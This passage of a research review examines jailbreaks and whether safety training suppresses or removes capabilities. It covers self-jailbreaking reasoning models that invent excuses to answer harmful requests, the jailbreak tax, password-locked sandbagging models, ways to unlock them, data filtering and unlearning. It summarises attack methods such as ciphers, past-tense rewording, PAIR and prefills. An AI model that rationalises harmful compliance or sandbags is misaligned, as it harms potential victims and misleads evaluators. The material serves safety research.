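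After reinforcement learning made the models willing to answer harmful requests, they also claimed to have carried out actions they could not perform. Llama accepted 97.0% of questions about nonexistent things, up from 16.0%. Kabir and Tiganj then rewarded the models for admitting when they couldn't do something. Fifty steps of this training reduced Llama's rate to 2.0% and Qwen's from 98.8% to 78.8%, but both models remained nearly as willing to answer harmful requests. A model's knowledge of its limits is evidently separate from its willingness to do harm.

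Kabir and Tiganj's fine-tuning results seem to conflict with those of Zhao and colleagues, who found that harmful fine-tuning barely changed the harm signal. But Zhao and colleagues read the signal from the activations, while Kabir and Tiganj relied on answers to a question, and a damaged model's answers may not reflect information it still contains. The amount of damage probably matters too. Kabir and Tiganj had to continue fine-tuning beyond a mild level to match the other models' compliance, and they used a much higher learning rate for it. They trained each version only once, so the ranking of the three routes is tentative.

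### Models that argue themselves into answering

In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2026) found models that identify a request as harmful and then answer it, even when no attack is used. They examined open-weight models that other developers had trained further, after safety training, to reason about mathematics, science or code. On 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, the models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time before the reasoning training and between 60% and 95% of the time after it.

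The models often made up their own excuse for complying. One model, asked to plan the theft of shoppers' card details, first noted that this was a serious crime. It then supposed that the user might be a security professional testing a shop's defences, though nothing in the request suggested this, and wrote the plan. GPT-5 labelled 20% to 60% of the successful cases as containing such an excuse, and its labels agreed well with the researchers' own. In more than 85% of the cases with an excuse, the reasoning also correctly described the request as harmful or illegal.

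When asked directly, the models labelled 95% to 99% of the requests unsafe. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because every request was harmful, so a model that labelled everything unsafe would have scored 100%. The models' unprompted remarks about crime and harm are more convincing.

To test the effect of the excuses, Yong and Bach took 102 cases from one model and had it rewrite each sentence containing an excuse to remove the excuse, leaving the earlier text unchanged. The original excuses raised an internal compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered a perceived-harm score by 2.9. The replacements changed the two scores by −0.2 and 0.1, respectively. Pushing the activations back towards perceived harm after an excuse restored refusals. The model's own reasoning therefore weakened the judgment of harm it had just expressed, rather than leaving that judgment intact while it answered.

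The excuses only partly explain why the model complies. After reasoning training, its compliance score was already much higher than before the training, even when it had read the request but not yet written anything. Mixing as few as 50 examples of reasoning about safety into the training data raised refusal rates above 95%, yet about 37% of the safe responses still contained an excuse. So a model with a strong enough tendency to refuse can still do so after writing an excuse.

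*Refusal Falls off a Cliff (2025)* places the failure even later. In poorly aligned reasoning models, a measure of the intention to refuse stayed about as high during the reasoning as in well-aligned models, then dropped sharply over the last few tokens before the answer. If the measure tracks what it appears to, these models are set to refuse during the reasoning and lose that tendency just before they answer.

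Agents that operate a computer show a similar gap between judgment and action. In *SEAM (2026)*, agents carried out between 18% and 51% of the harmful actions on offer. When asked separately about the actions they carried out, they had said to stop for 81% to 89% of them. But answering correctly when asked doesn't mean that an agent applied that judgment when it acted. In 98.8% of harmful runs by agents that did not reason first, the agent never mentioned the fact that made the action harmful. Those agents also said to stop on 38% to 44% of harmless versions of the tasks, so their judgment was poor even when they were asked directly.

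### The argument that refusal is a proxy

In *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* (February 2026), Andréoletti uses results like these to argue against the view that capable models will learn human values fairly easily because their training data is full of them. If that view were right, a rule against helping people cause obvious serious harm should be among the easiest to learn, because it is simple, the data contains many examples of it, and companies have spent years reinforcing it.

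Andréoletti limits the argument to blatant cases, such as a request for a nerve agent recipe. Nobody rewarded a model for answering those, so the training signal was correct. The model can also identify the request as harmful, apparently even while it is jailbroken. Yet it complies when someone translates the request, puts it in the past tense or embeds it in a data file, none of which would fool a person who understood the rule. Andréoletti concludes that the model learned narrow proxies that produce refusals on the training distribution and fail elsewhere. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, a form of inner misalignment in which a model trained towards one goal pursues another that coincided with it in training.

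The evidence supports part of this argument. Refusal and recognition of harm are separable inside models, and an attacker can often suppress refusal while recognition remains. But the argument also requires the model to recognise harm under the same trivial changes that make it comply, and often it doesn't. Disguising a request as code suppressed the harm signal at first. Aziz and colleagues found that in low-resource languages the signal still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones, but was often too weak to trigger a refusal. Missing the harm in a Zulu request is a failure of recognition, whatever the model's goals are.

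When a jailbroken model still recognises harm, its failure to refuse could be explained by a bad proxy, but also by a general but fallible disposition to refuse. Such a disposition would also fail under pressure to comply, as refusals do with many-shot prompts and role-play. A bad proxy should fail even without pressure, whenever a request looks unlike those in training. Rewording a request in the past tense puts no obvious pressure on a model, so it is a better example for Andréoletti than most of the others on the list.

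### Another character, a deceived model, or an unavoidable weakness

According to one reply beneath the post, a language model has no single set of values to misalign. It simulates characters, and a jailbreak can replace the helpful assistant, who would have refused, with a character who has no scruples. This explanation fits role-play attacks well, and it predicts the role-play result in HARC, a high harm signal with a low refusal signal. It also fits many-shot prompts and gradual escalation over a conversation. It explains little about jailbreaks that use encodings or the past tense, because these introduce no new character. It also fits the self-jailbreaking models poorly. In one example from Yong and Bach, the model called itself a responsible AI assistant while making excuses for the user.

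Andréoletti accepts that values may belong to characters but argues that the safety of the whole system is what matters. On this view, which seems about right, jailbreaks are strong evidence that training has not made the assistant character dominant, but weak evidence that the assistant itself isn't aligned. For someone worried about misuse, it makes little difference which character wrote the harmful instructions.

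Others replied that a good agent can be deceived into doing harm, like the hero of the novel *Ender's Game*, who destroys a planet in what he believes is a simulation. Some jailbreaks invent circumstances in which answering would be the right thing to do, and a commenter argued that such stories could only work on a model with some grasp of morality. But a model could follow a moral argument without being committed to morality, as a cynic can. If deception explains an attack, the harm signal should fall, as it did for rewritten requests. Zhao and colleagues' detector still found harm in 75% of persuasion prompts on Qwen2, so most of those prompts apparently did not convince the model that the request was harmless. Deception explains even less about attacks that state the request openly, such as prefills. And no user lied to the self-jailbreaking models, which made up the false circumstances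 themselves.

A further objection is that some input can make almost any system fail. A commenter observed that cryptographic systems give way to the right password and that people have weaknesses too. What matters is how expensive the input is to find. Similarly, *Eliciting bad contexts* includes the objection that, with enough optimisation of its input, one can get a language model to say nearly anything, so the mere existence of a bad output can't define misalignment. (Another commenter on Andréoletti's post cited the theorem of Wolf and colleagues for a similar claim but later retracted that reading of it.)

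This reply is convincing for nonsense strings that an attacker finds by automated search, but not for simple translation or a change of tense, which anyone can try in a minute. By the commenter's own standard of how much effort an attack takes, these easy attacks are the ones that should worry a developer. Some readable jailbreaks fall in between, since carefully tuned prompts lose much of their effect when paraphrased, according to one commenter.

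| Attack or failure | Recognition of harm | Reply that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted character | Survives | Another character |
| Many examples of compliance | Apparently weakens in two small models | Another character |
| Persuasion with a false story | Usually survives on Qwen2 | Deception, in a minority of cases |
| Rewritten request | Falls, then returns during the answer | Deception, at least at first |
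| Request disguised as code | Falls, then partly returns | Deception, in a loose sense |
| Low-resource language | Weakens | None, since the model partly misses the harm |
| Nonsense found by search | Mixed evidence | Unavoidable weakness |
| Past tense | Not measured in these studies | None |
| Self-jailbreaking | Stated, then weakened by the model's reasoning | None |

### Gated capability and gated values

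A jailbreak can be evidence of a gated capability without being evidence of a gated value, and vice versa. A model that is deceived into giving an accurate recipe has revealed a capability, but its values may still be what its developers intended. A model that eagerly agrees to a task it can't perform has revealed willingness but no hidden skill. Kabir and Tiganj's models showed this kind of willingness whenever they claimed to have carried out an impossible action.

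Showing that a value is gated requires evidence that the model aims to avoid harm and that this aim governs its behaviour only under some conditions. Recognising harm is not enough, because a model can classify requests correctly without any tendency to avoid the harmful ones. The ability to recognise harm also starts to develop during pretraining. *Harmfulness directions in olmo* reports that directions from late in pretraining can already steer the finished chat model, though directions from later stages of training do so much more effectively. So when Andréoletti says that a model knows the rule and breaks it, the knowledge may come largely from pretraining and need not show that safety training instilled the aim.

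Restoring refusal with a reminder looks like better evidence that a jailbroken model still recognises harm, since Qwen's harm score fell from 5.0 to 1.0 without any change to its weights. But the reminder is itself an instruction, so a model that does whatever it is told might refuse only because the prompt asks it to consider refusing. A reminder that mentioned safety without suggesting refusal would be a cleaner test.

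Tests of values also have to look beyond harmful requests. Yong's *"Emergent misalignment" vs "Jailbroken models"* distinguishes the two by what researchers measure. Jailbreak studies mostly count answers to harmful requests, while studies of emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, use a much wider range of questions. A model should look normal on those questions if it has only become willing to answer harmful requests, but not if its values have changed.

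Kabir and Tiganj's broader tests gave different results for Qwen and Llama. After reinforcement learning, Qwen still scored 92.2% on a test of judgments about virtue, and its TruthfulQA score fell only from 62.9% to 60.0%. Llama's scores fell further, from 87.0% to 70.2% on the virtue test and from 55.0% to 45.0% on TruthfulQA. The training seems to have changed little in Qwen beyond its willingness to comply, whereas it changed something broader in Llama. However, these tests measure what a model judges to be right or true, and a model that judges well can still act badly.

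## How capable models remain after a jailbreak

A jailbroken model may give an answer that isn't useful. To find out whether the model is as capable as it would have been without safety training, researchers need questions with checkable answers and a measure of what the model could do before it learned to refuse. Studies of harmful requests usually have neither, because few people can tell a working recipe for a nerve agent from one that only looks plausible, and developers seldom release versions of their models without safety training.

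### Willing answers of little use

In 2024, Souly and colleagues used their StrongREJECT judge to score 37 jailbreaks on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B. Most produced poor answers, although many jailbreak papers had reported success rates near 100%. On GPT-4o, only two of the 37 averaged above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Judging attacks by searching the answers for refusal phrases had also misled researchers about which attacks worked best. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the ranking from this method had a correlation of −0.39 with the ranking by human judges, so the attacks it ranked highest tended to be weak.

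Souly and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks make models less capable. They tested this in two settings where the model had no reason to refuse, so any drop in quality had to come from the attack. They ran the attacks on Dolphin, the model fine-tuned to answer harmful requests, and on GPT-4o with harmless MMLU questions. In both tests, the attacks that best suppressed refusals in ordinary models tended to give the worst results. Part of that pattern may come from how they measured refusals. They searched for refusal phrases, which also disappear when an attack makes a model write nonsense. The drop in quality doesn't depend on that phrase search.

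Low average scores offer developers little reassurance, because an attacker who tried every jailbreak and kept the best answer to each request would have scored at least 0.95 on all three models.

StrongREJECT rates how specific and convincing an answer is, not whether it is true. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) sets a stricter standard, requiring a response to be relevant, factually correct, in a workable order and complete enough to use. Applying that standard to weapons questions takes reliable evidence about dangerous subjects.

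### A refusal built around mathematics

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided the problem by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They first measured how often a model answered the questions correctly, then trained or instructed it to refuse them, jailbroke it, and checked its new answers.

Their five benchmarks drew on biology questions from WMDP (a test of knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction), grade-school mathematics from GSM8K, and competition mathematics from MATH. They made the Llama 3.1 models refuse these questions either with a standing instruction that the attacker could not edit or by fine-tuning on about 9,000 to 10,000 examples of refusals. The 70-billion-parameter model then refused 99.6% of the grade-school problems under the instruction and 95.5% after fine-tuning. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they relied on its existing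 safety training and used GPT-4o to reword arithmetic problems to be about subjects such as bombs or drug trafficking, without changing the sums. Claude refused 92.8% of the reworded problems.

They defined the jailbreak tax as the share of the original accuracy that a model loses:

$$\text{jailbreak tax}=\frac{A_{\text{original}}-A_{\text{jailbroken}}}{A_{\text{original}}}$$

Here *A*<sub>original</sub> is the model's accuracy before it learned to refuse, and *A*<sub>jailbroken</sub> is its accuracy on the questions it answered under attack. Leaving out the questions it still refused separates ability from willingness to answer. Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9% of the grade-school problems, so a tax of 91% means about 8.5% of its jailbroken answers were right.

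This is the cleanest available test of what a jailbreak recovers, because the researchers knew what the model could do before they taught it to refuse. When a jailbroken model answers a real request about nerve agents badly, it may never have learned the subject, safety training may have removed the knowledge, or the attack may have made the answer worse. Here the researchers could rule out the first explanation and test the second.

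### Cheap and costly attacks

They tried eight attacks. Two directly reversed the refusal, one with a counter-instruction and the other by fine-tuning on ordinary questions and answers. The other six were many-shot prompting, two automated searches for text that makes the model comply, translation, and two methods (PAIR and TAP) in which a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt until the target answers.

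With the counter-instruction, the 70B model lost no accuracy in biology or grade-school mathematics, and with fine-tuning or many-shot prompting it lost little. An instruction could not have restored the model's arithmetic if teaching it to refuse had destroyed that ability. Models taught to refuse mathematics did as well as before on social science and humanities, and models taught to refuse biology did as well as before on mathematics.

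Other attacks reduced accuracy far more. Nikolić and colleagues report losses of up to 92% in mathematics, with PAIR causing the largest. On the hardest competition problems, PAIR reduced the 70B model's accuracy by more than 80%, while TAP and translation reduced it by more than 40%. Problem difficulty doesn't explain these losses, because PAIR and TAP reduced accuracy even more on grade-school arithmetic. An attack's success at getting answers also poorly predicted how accurate those answers were.

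This result seems to conflict with Souly and colleagues' tests, where PAIR was one of the two most effective attacks, but the tasks were very different. If rewriting slightly changes a request for harmful advice, the model can still give specific and convincing advice, whereas a slight change to a mathematics problem gives it a different answer. Nikolić and colleagues told the rewriting model not to change the question itself, but the text it added around the question could still have distracted the target model.

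Claude answered more than 99% of the reworded problems under the PAIR and TAP attacks, and its accuracy fell by up to 26%. The strange subject matter alone might have caused such a drop, so the researchers also made a version of each problem about harmless oddities such as unicorns and magic potions, and kept only the problems that Claude solved in that version.

The low jailbreak tax for many-shot prompting is less certain in biology, where the attack worked on fewer than 20% of the questions. The formula compares the model's accuracy on the questions it agrees to answer with its original accuracy on the whole set. The answered questions may be easier than the rest, so the formula could understate the tax.

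The experiments by Nikolić and colleagues have a more basic limit. They show that a model can learn to refuse a subject without losing its grasp of it, but not that this happens with knowledge of dangerous pathogens. The Llama refusals were new and covered one narrow topic, so they may be much easier to separate from the model's knowledge than refusals from a developer's full safety training. Claude's refusals came from real safety training, but nobody designed that training to remove arithmetic.

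### Smaller losses in newer models

In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much capability newer and more capable models lose when jailbroken. All four authors work at Anthropic, and they tested only Claude models. They collected 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers attacking deployed safeguards, and 19 of the 28 disguise the text with a cipher. They applied each jailbreak to five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology.

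For every combination of model, jailbreak and benchmark, they tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best score. They did the same without a jailbreak to get a baseline. The loss is then

$$\text{loss}=1-\frac{\text{best accuracy with the jailbreak}}{\text{best accuracy without it}}$$

and they averaged it over jailbreaks and benchmarks. The table shows the average loss over all five benchmarks, along with accuracy before and after jailbreaking on three of them. The average losses for the four middle rows follow from the accuracies that Zhu and colleagues published.

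| Claude model | Average loss | WMDP biology | Graduate science (GPQA Diamond) | Cloning problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 33.1% | 82.2% → 55.1% | 64.6% → 39.1% | 57.6% → 39.7% |
| Sonnet 4 | 24.3% | 85.5% → 73.8% | 70.2% → 51.4% | 63.6% → 44.7% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 18.6% | 86.4% → 77.8% | 74.2% → 56.6% | 66.7% → 48.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 11.8% | 88.5% → 82.4% | 83.3% → 68.5% | 75.8% → 62.7% |
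| Opus 4.6 | 11.4% | 88.7% → 83.5% | 85.9% → 70.9% | 75.8% → 62.7% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum reasoning | 7.7% | 89.9% → 87.8% | 92.4% → 87.3% | 97.0% → 73.2% |

Opus 4.6's average accuracy loss of 7.7% applies only when the model reasons at maximum effort. Even at that setting, it lost about a quarter of its accuracy on the cloning problems, which require planning multi-step laboratory work with DNA, but an average of only 3.5% on the other four benchmarks.

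Multiple-choice tests also make losses look smaller than they are. A WMDP question has four options, so guessing alone scores 25%. Haiku's margin over guessing fell from 57.2 points to 30.1, a loss of 47% rather than the 33% the formula gives.

Jailbreaks generally reduced accuracy more on tasks that need more reasoning. Zhu and colleagues estimated how much reasoning a benchmark needs by comparing models' accuracy with and without reasoning before the answer, with no jailbreak. Reasoning raised accuracy by about 25 points on GPQA Diamond and about 1 point on WMDP. Across all the models, jailbroken versions lost an average of 21.8% of their accuracy on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on WMDP. The researchers call the pattern suggestive because they used only five benchmarks, which also differ in other ways.

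In a preliminary test on open-ended biology research tasks, Zhu and colleagues also found that nine jailbreaks reduced scores by an average of 40%. They used a "helpful-only" version of Opus 4.6, trained without the usual refusals, so refusals are unlikely to explain the loss. Some of the loss came from badly adapted prompts, since the text of one attack interfered with the task instructions.

Nikolić and colleagues compared Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and found that the jailbreak tax was no lower for larger models. Their result may differ from Zhu and colleagues' because the attacks were different. A more capable model is better at recovering a question from a cipher, but it can't recover a question that another model garbled while rewriting it. In a sample of transcripts, Zhu and colleagues found that success at decoding the question correlated strongly with accuracy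 (0.79), and that Opus 4.5 could read ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not.

Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers' safety cases not depend on jailbreaks making models less capable. The study provides much less evidence on whether safety training gates capabilities, because the questions were harmless and the models answered them without any attack, so the jailbreaks had no refusal to get past. The baseline was also the safety-trained model itself. If Anthropic's training had removed some knowledge, the model would lack it with or without a jailbreak, and the measured loss could still be zero.

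### Capabilities locked behind a password

The constructed refusals in *The Jailbreak Tax* stopped models from answering. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, built a different kind of gate, in which the model answers, but badly. They fine-tuned a capable model to answer as well as it could when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. In the programming task, a 7-billion-parameter coding model learned to write code as poorly as a 1-billion-parameter model.

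A tester without the password would see a cooperative model with little ability, and a judge like StrongREJECT would score it accordingly, but anyone with the password can confirm that the model has the ability. Poor answers from a willing model therefore don't prove that it lacks the capability.

Greenblatt and colleagues then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. On programming and mathematics, fine-tuning on a single good solution was often enough to restore most of it. One worked solution can't teach a model to program, so the model must already have had the ability. Recovering performance on multiple-choice questions from MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer carries so little information. Training on one subject often restored performance on others, even when the researchers had locked each subject with its own password.

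They also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model received no solutions, only feedback on whether its own attempts were right. This recovered most of the programming ability, as long as the locked model sometimes succeeded by itself. It worked poorly in mathematics, even though the capability survived, because the locked model imitated a very weak model and produced almost no correct attempts to reward.

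One objection is that fine-tuning tends to make superficial changes, so a lock added by fine-tuning would be easy to remove. To test this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained tiny models from scratch on an artificial task, with the lock in place from the start. Unlocking these models took two to four times as much data, but the total was still small. On most tasks, the locked model also differed from natural cases because it learned to respond to the password by imitating a separate model that the researchers had trained to do especially well at the task. This may have made the hidden skill easier to recover than one that a model picked up in passing during pretraining.

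In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic tested whether such locks could be detected. (Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test.) One team prepared five models, some of them locked, and another tried to identify the locked ones. The second team classified only one model correctly at first, and two once it could train the models. Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration still unlocked every locked model on the demonstrated task, though the researchers confirmed this for one of them only after the exercise.

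Two of their results complicate the use of relearning speed as evidence. Models that had never been locked also improved after one demonstration, by 10 points in some cases. One locked model gained about 35 points on a hacking task after training, though supplying its password raised its score by only 13. Much of that gain can't have come from removing the lock, so a quick improvement after training isn't enough to show that someone had hidden the ability. Researchers also need to compare it with the improvement in a model that was never locked.

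The other complication is that removing refusals did not restore the hidden abilities. When Taylor and colleagues trained the models to answer harmful requests, refusals dropped to nearly zero, but performance on most tests got worse. A model can thus have separate gates on willingness and competence, and removing the first can leave the second in place. Ordinary refusal training doesn't teach a model to give deliberately poor answers, so there is no particular reason to expect a competence gate in commercial models, but removing refusals wouldn't reveal one if it existed.

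### Opening a lock with a fixed edit

Later work opens such locks without any retraining. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, compared a model's activations with and without the password and found a direction **v** that separates the two. They then replaced each activation **h** at a few layers with

$$\mathbf{h}'=\mathbf{h}-(\mathbf{h}^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{v})\,\mathbf{v}+t\,\mathbf{v}$$

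where **v** has length 1 and *t* is the typical value along that direction when the model is unlocked. Setting *t* to zero gives the deletion that Arditi and colleagues used on refusal. The value of *t* is the same for every question, so the edit can't tell the model any answers.

Across eleven locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, changing this direction recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between locked and unlocked accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Changing a random direction recovered nothing. A direction computed from grade-school science questions also recovered hidden answers to WMDP questions, so the lock did not depend on the subject.

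Le and colleagues describe the lock as a gate with a threshold. In one small Qwen model, the value along **v** was about −28 when locked and +68 when unlocked. As they raised it, accuracy stayed low and then climbed steeply at a value of about 31, around 61% of the way from locked to unlocked. Deleting the direction sets the value to 0, which is below the threshold, and it recovered only 26% of the gap in that model. An edit can therefore fail because it sets the right quantity to the wrong value, so the failure alone is poor evidence that a capability is gone.

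Locks that the researchers installed by instruction, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning each had a different direction, so no single direction unlocks all of them. The edits also failed on models with circuit-breaking, a defence that trains a model to scramble its internal activity when it handles forbidden material.

In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) instructed models to answer wrongly, then recovered part of the suppressed accuracy by switching off a small share of attention heads, the components through which a model draws on earlier text. In four models, switching off heads chosen by their method worked better than switching off the same number at random. The same change lowered accuracy by at most 1.25 points when the models were answering honestly. Switching off parts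 of a network can't add knowledge to it, so the recovered answers must already have been available to the models. But an instruction to answer wrongly is one of the weakest ways to gate a capability.

### Where the loss comes from

A jailbreak tax can have three causes. The attack may garble the question or surround it with distracting text. The model may understand the question but have to answer under worse conditions, such as in a cipher or without reasoning first. Or safety training may have removed some of the ability. Only the third cause is evidence against gating, and different controls help test for each.

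| Control | Cause it tests for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Run the attack on a model that wouldn't refuse | Damage from the attack | Large losses in Dolphin, and 40% on research tasks for helpful-only Opus 4.6 |
| Check whether the model decoded the question | Garbled question, as opposed to poor conditions | Decoding success closely tracked accuracy |
| Reword the question harmlessly | Unfamiliar subject matter | Claude solved the harmless versions but did worse under attack |
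| Reverse the refusal directly | Loss of ability from refusal training | Little or no loss |
| Ask about unrelated subjects | General damage from refusal training | No significant change |

Most of the loss of accuracy in these studies evidently comes from the attacks themselves. They lower accuracy even in models with no refusal to overcome, while the gentlest ways of reversing a refusal lower it by almost nothing. Struppek and colleagues' results with prefills fit this, since most of gpt-oss-120B's loss came from skipping its reasoning. The results of deleting the refusal direction also fit, since the loss depended heavily on the tool used.

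The best attack therefore matters more than the average one. If one method restores a model's full accuracy, the ability survived, even if nine others do badly. A large loss of accuracy under every known attack would be stronger evidence against the gating claim, but still ambiguous, because a better attack might exist.

The experiments with constructed gates are strong evidence that training can suppress an ability without removing it. They can't establish that commercial safety training has done this to dangerous knowledge, because the researchers chose which abilities to suppress and how strongly. To settle that, researchers would need to put hazardous questions with checkable answers to both a jailbroken model and a version of the same model without safety training. Nikolić and colleagues ask developers to give researchers access to such versions. Anthropic has at least one, a helpful-only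 Opus 4.6, but Zhu and colleagues used it to measure how much the attacks reduced performance and did not compare its knowledge with that of the ordinary model.

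## Models that never learned the material, or were trained to forget it

Small edits and brief retraining can bring back answers that a model had stopped giving, which suggests that the information was in the model all along. To test this, researchers need a comparison model that lacks the information. An attack that works on a model that only refuses should get nothing useful from one that never learned the subject. If it worked equally well on both, the attack itself would have to be supplying the answers, and its success would not be evidence that the knowledge survived safety training.

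### Pretraining with the dangerous text left out

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built such models in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one on all the data. For the others, they removed text about biological threats, using a list of 6,178 technical terms that another language model had extracted from research papers on the subject. The strict filter dropped every document with two or more of these terms, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9% in a shorter final stage. A milder version used a trained classifier in the final stage to put harmless documents back.

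The researchers used the biology questions from WMDP to measure what the models had learned. A model can score 46% on these questions by always choosing the longest answer, so the researchers removed every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, they hid the options and checked to which of the four answers the model assigned the highest probability. Guessing scores 25% on both versions.

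| Training data | Threat questions, options shown | Threat questions, options hidden | General knowledge (MMLU) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% | 56.05% |
| Strict filter in both stages | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% | 55.53% |
| Strict filter, then classifier | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% | 57.88% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the answer options were hidden, but kept at least half of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing when the options were shown. Some of that margin may come from leftover knowledge and some from skill at taking tests. Extra training on nearly 100,000 multiple-choice documents raised the filtered and unfiltered scores by about 2 points each, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain the gap between the models.

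These models are small, and even the unfiltered one answered only about half of the full WMDP biology test correctly. Newer work suggests that filtering also works in larger models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, and the effect grew with scale. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports a similar trend in models that predict protein sequences. Leaving out viral proteins made these models worse only at viral proteins, and restoring the lost ability required more resources in larger models.

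### The same retraining on ignorant and suppressed models

O'Brien and colleagues also applied the circuit-breaking defence to the unfiltered model, scrambling its internal activity on forbidden material. The resulting model had learned the biology but did about as badly on the threat questions as the filtered models.

They then trained both kinds of model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The circuit-broken model's score on the threat questions soon recovered, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. The articles can't have taught the answers, or the filtered models would have learned them too. Circuit-breaking must therefore have hidden the knowledge without deleting it. This is nearly the comparison needed to test the gating claim, except that the suppressed model had learned to garble its answers instead of refusing. None of the models had refusal training, so the study doesn't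 show what a standard jailbreak would get from a filtered model that also refuses.

The researchers next trained the models on the missing subject, using the research papers behind WMDP. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than ten times as much as earlier defences had withstood. In the experiment by Qi and colleagues, six updates removed most of Llama 2's refusals. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one measures accuracy and the other measures willingness to answer. Still, such a large gap is hard to explain if refusal training had deleted knowledge comparable to what the filter kept out.

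Ten thousand steps is not much protection against misuse. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect good training data to be harder to get than computing power, since the WMDP materials reportedly cost over $200,000 to make.

### Answers supplied in the prompt

Filtering removed facts from the models, but they could still use those facts when the prompt supplied them. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract.

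Long prefills and many-shot prompts also supply harmful text, so a model without the relevant knowledge could still give a fairly good answer.

The circuit-broken models failed these questions even with the abstract in the prompt. A suppressed model can therefore score lower than one that never learned the subject, so a very low score isn't evidence that the knowledge was removed. None of the defences, alone or combined, held when the researchers first fine-tuned the model on the subject and then supplied the abstract.

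### Facts that return without retraining on them

Filtering only helps if the developer does it before pretraining, whereas unlearning is training meant to delete knowledge from a finished model. One unlearning method trains the model to predict the unwanted text badly while still predicting other text well. Another, RMU, pushes the model's activations in a random direction whenever the model processes the unwanted material.

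Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, gave a strict definition of success. Let *Y* be the answer to a question, θ the model's original weights and *U* the unlearning procedure. The information is gone only if

$$I\big(U(\theta),\,Y\big)=0$$

where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it had dated from 1949 and the training text had said so, the weights after successful unlearning should be no different, apart from chance variation.

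Deeb and Roger tested indirectly whether unlearning removes facts from a model's weights. They made Llama 3 8B unlearn a set of facts, such as the years of major events in the twentieth century. They then retrained it on 628 questions about some of those facts and tested it on 157 questions about the others. They chose facts that reveal almost nothing about one another. For example, knowing when a treaty was signed doesn't tell you when a bridge opened. If the model recalls facts it wasn't retrained on, they must still have been in the weights, and the retraining can only have undone a general tendency to withhold answers of that kind.

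Their measure was

$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model on the untrained facts, after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model on the same facts, after the same retraining}}$$

For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three unlearning methods tested, as long as the model kept at least 95% of its accuracy on other material after unlearning. This measure slightly overstates recovery because it counts lucky guesses. If the original model scored 70% on four-option questions, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 62%. That is still most of the knowledge, at 81% of the original margin over the 25% expected from guessing.

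As a control, Deeb and Roger invented random birthdays for random names. A model that had never seen them got at most 31.2% right after the same retraining, not far above guessing, so the retraining doesn't teach facts it leaves out. On the dates, they also applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on other material fell to 25%. Retraining still restored much of the information RMU was meant to remove, so weak unlearning doesn't explain the recovery.

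Unlearning was more effective when the researchers first taught the model the birthdays by fine-tuning and then made it unlearn them. Two of the three methods left recovery rates below 35%. Facts that a model learned late may be easier to delete, so unlearning tests that use freshly taught facts may overstate how well a method works.

If methods designed to delete knowledge leave most of it in place, as the recovery figures suggest, then ordinary refusal training, which isn't designed to delete any, is unlikely to have removed much by accident. This isn't conclusive, because developers train their models for much longer than Deeb and Roger did, and Arora and colleagues found that enough fine-tuning damaged what their small models knew.

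Newer reviews also describe deletion as difficult. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, classifies most gradient-based unlearning methods as behavioural suppression and calls true forgetting an open challenge. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes knowledge as hard to remove once a model has learned it, and gives this as a reason to work on the pretraining data instead.

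### Matching outputs with different weights

These methods may fail because they are crude, and training a model to behave exactly like one that never learned the material might work better. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this in an idealised setting in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained one small model on English and Korean text and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions on both languages, until the KL divergence between the two was close to zero.

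The bilingual model's outputs now showed no more knowledge of Korean than the other model's. But when the researchers trained both models on Korean, the bilingual one learned much faster. They also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to copy the same predictions, and it learned Korean about as slowly as the model that had never been trained on it. The researchers found the same pattern with arithmetic, using multiplication and division in place of Korean.

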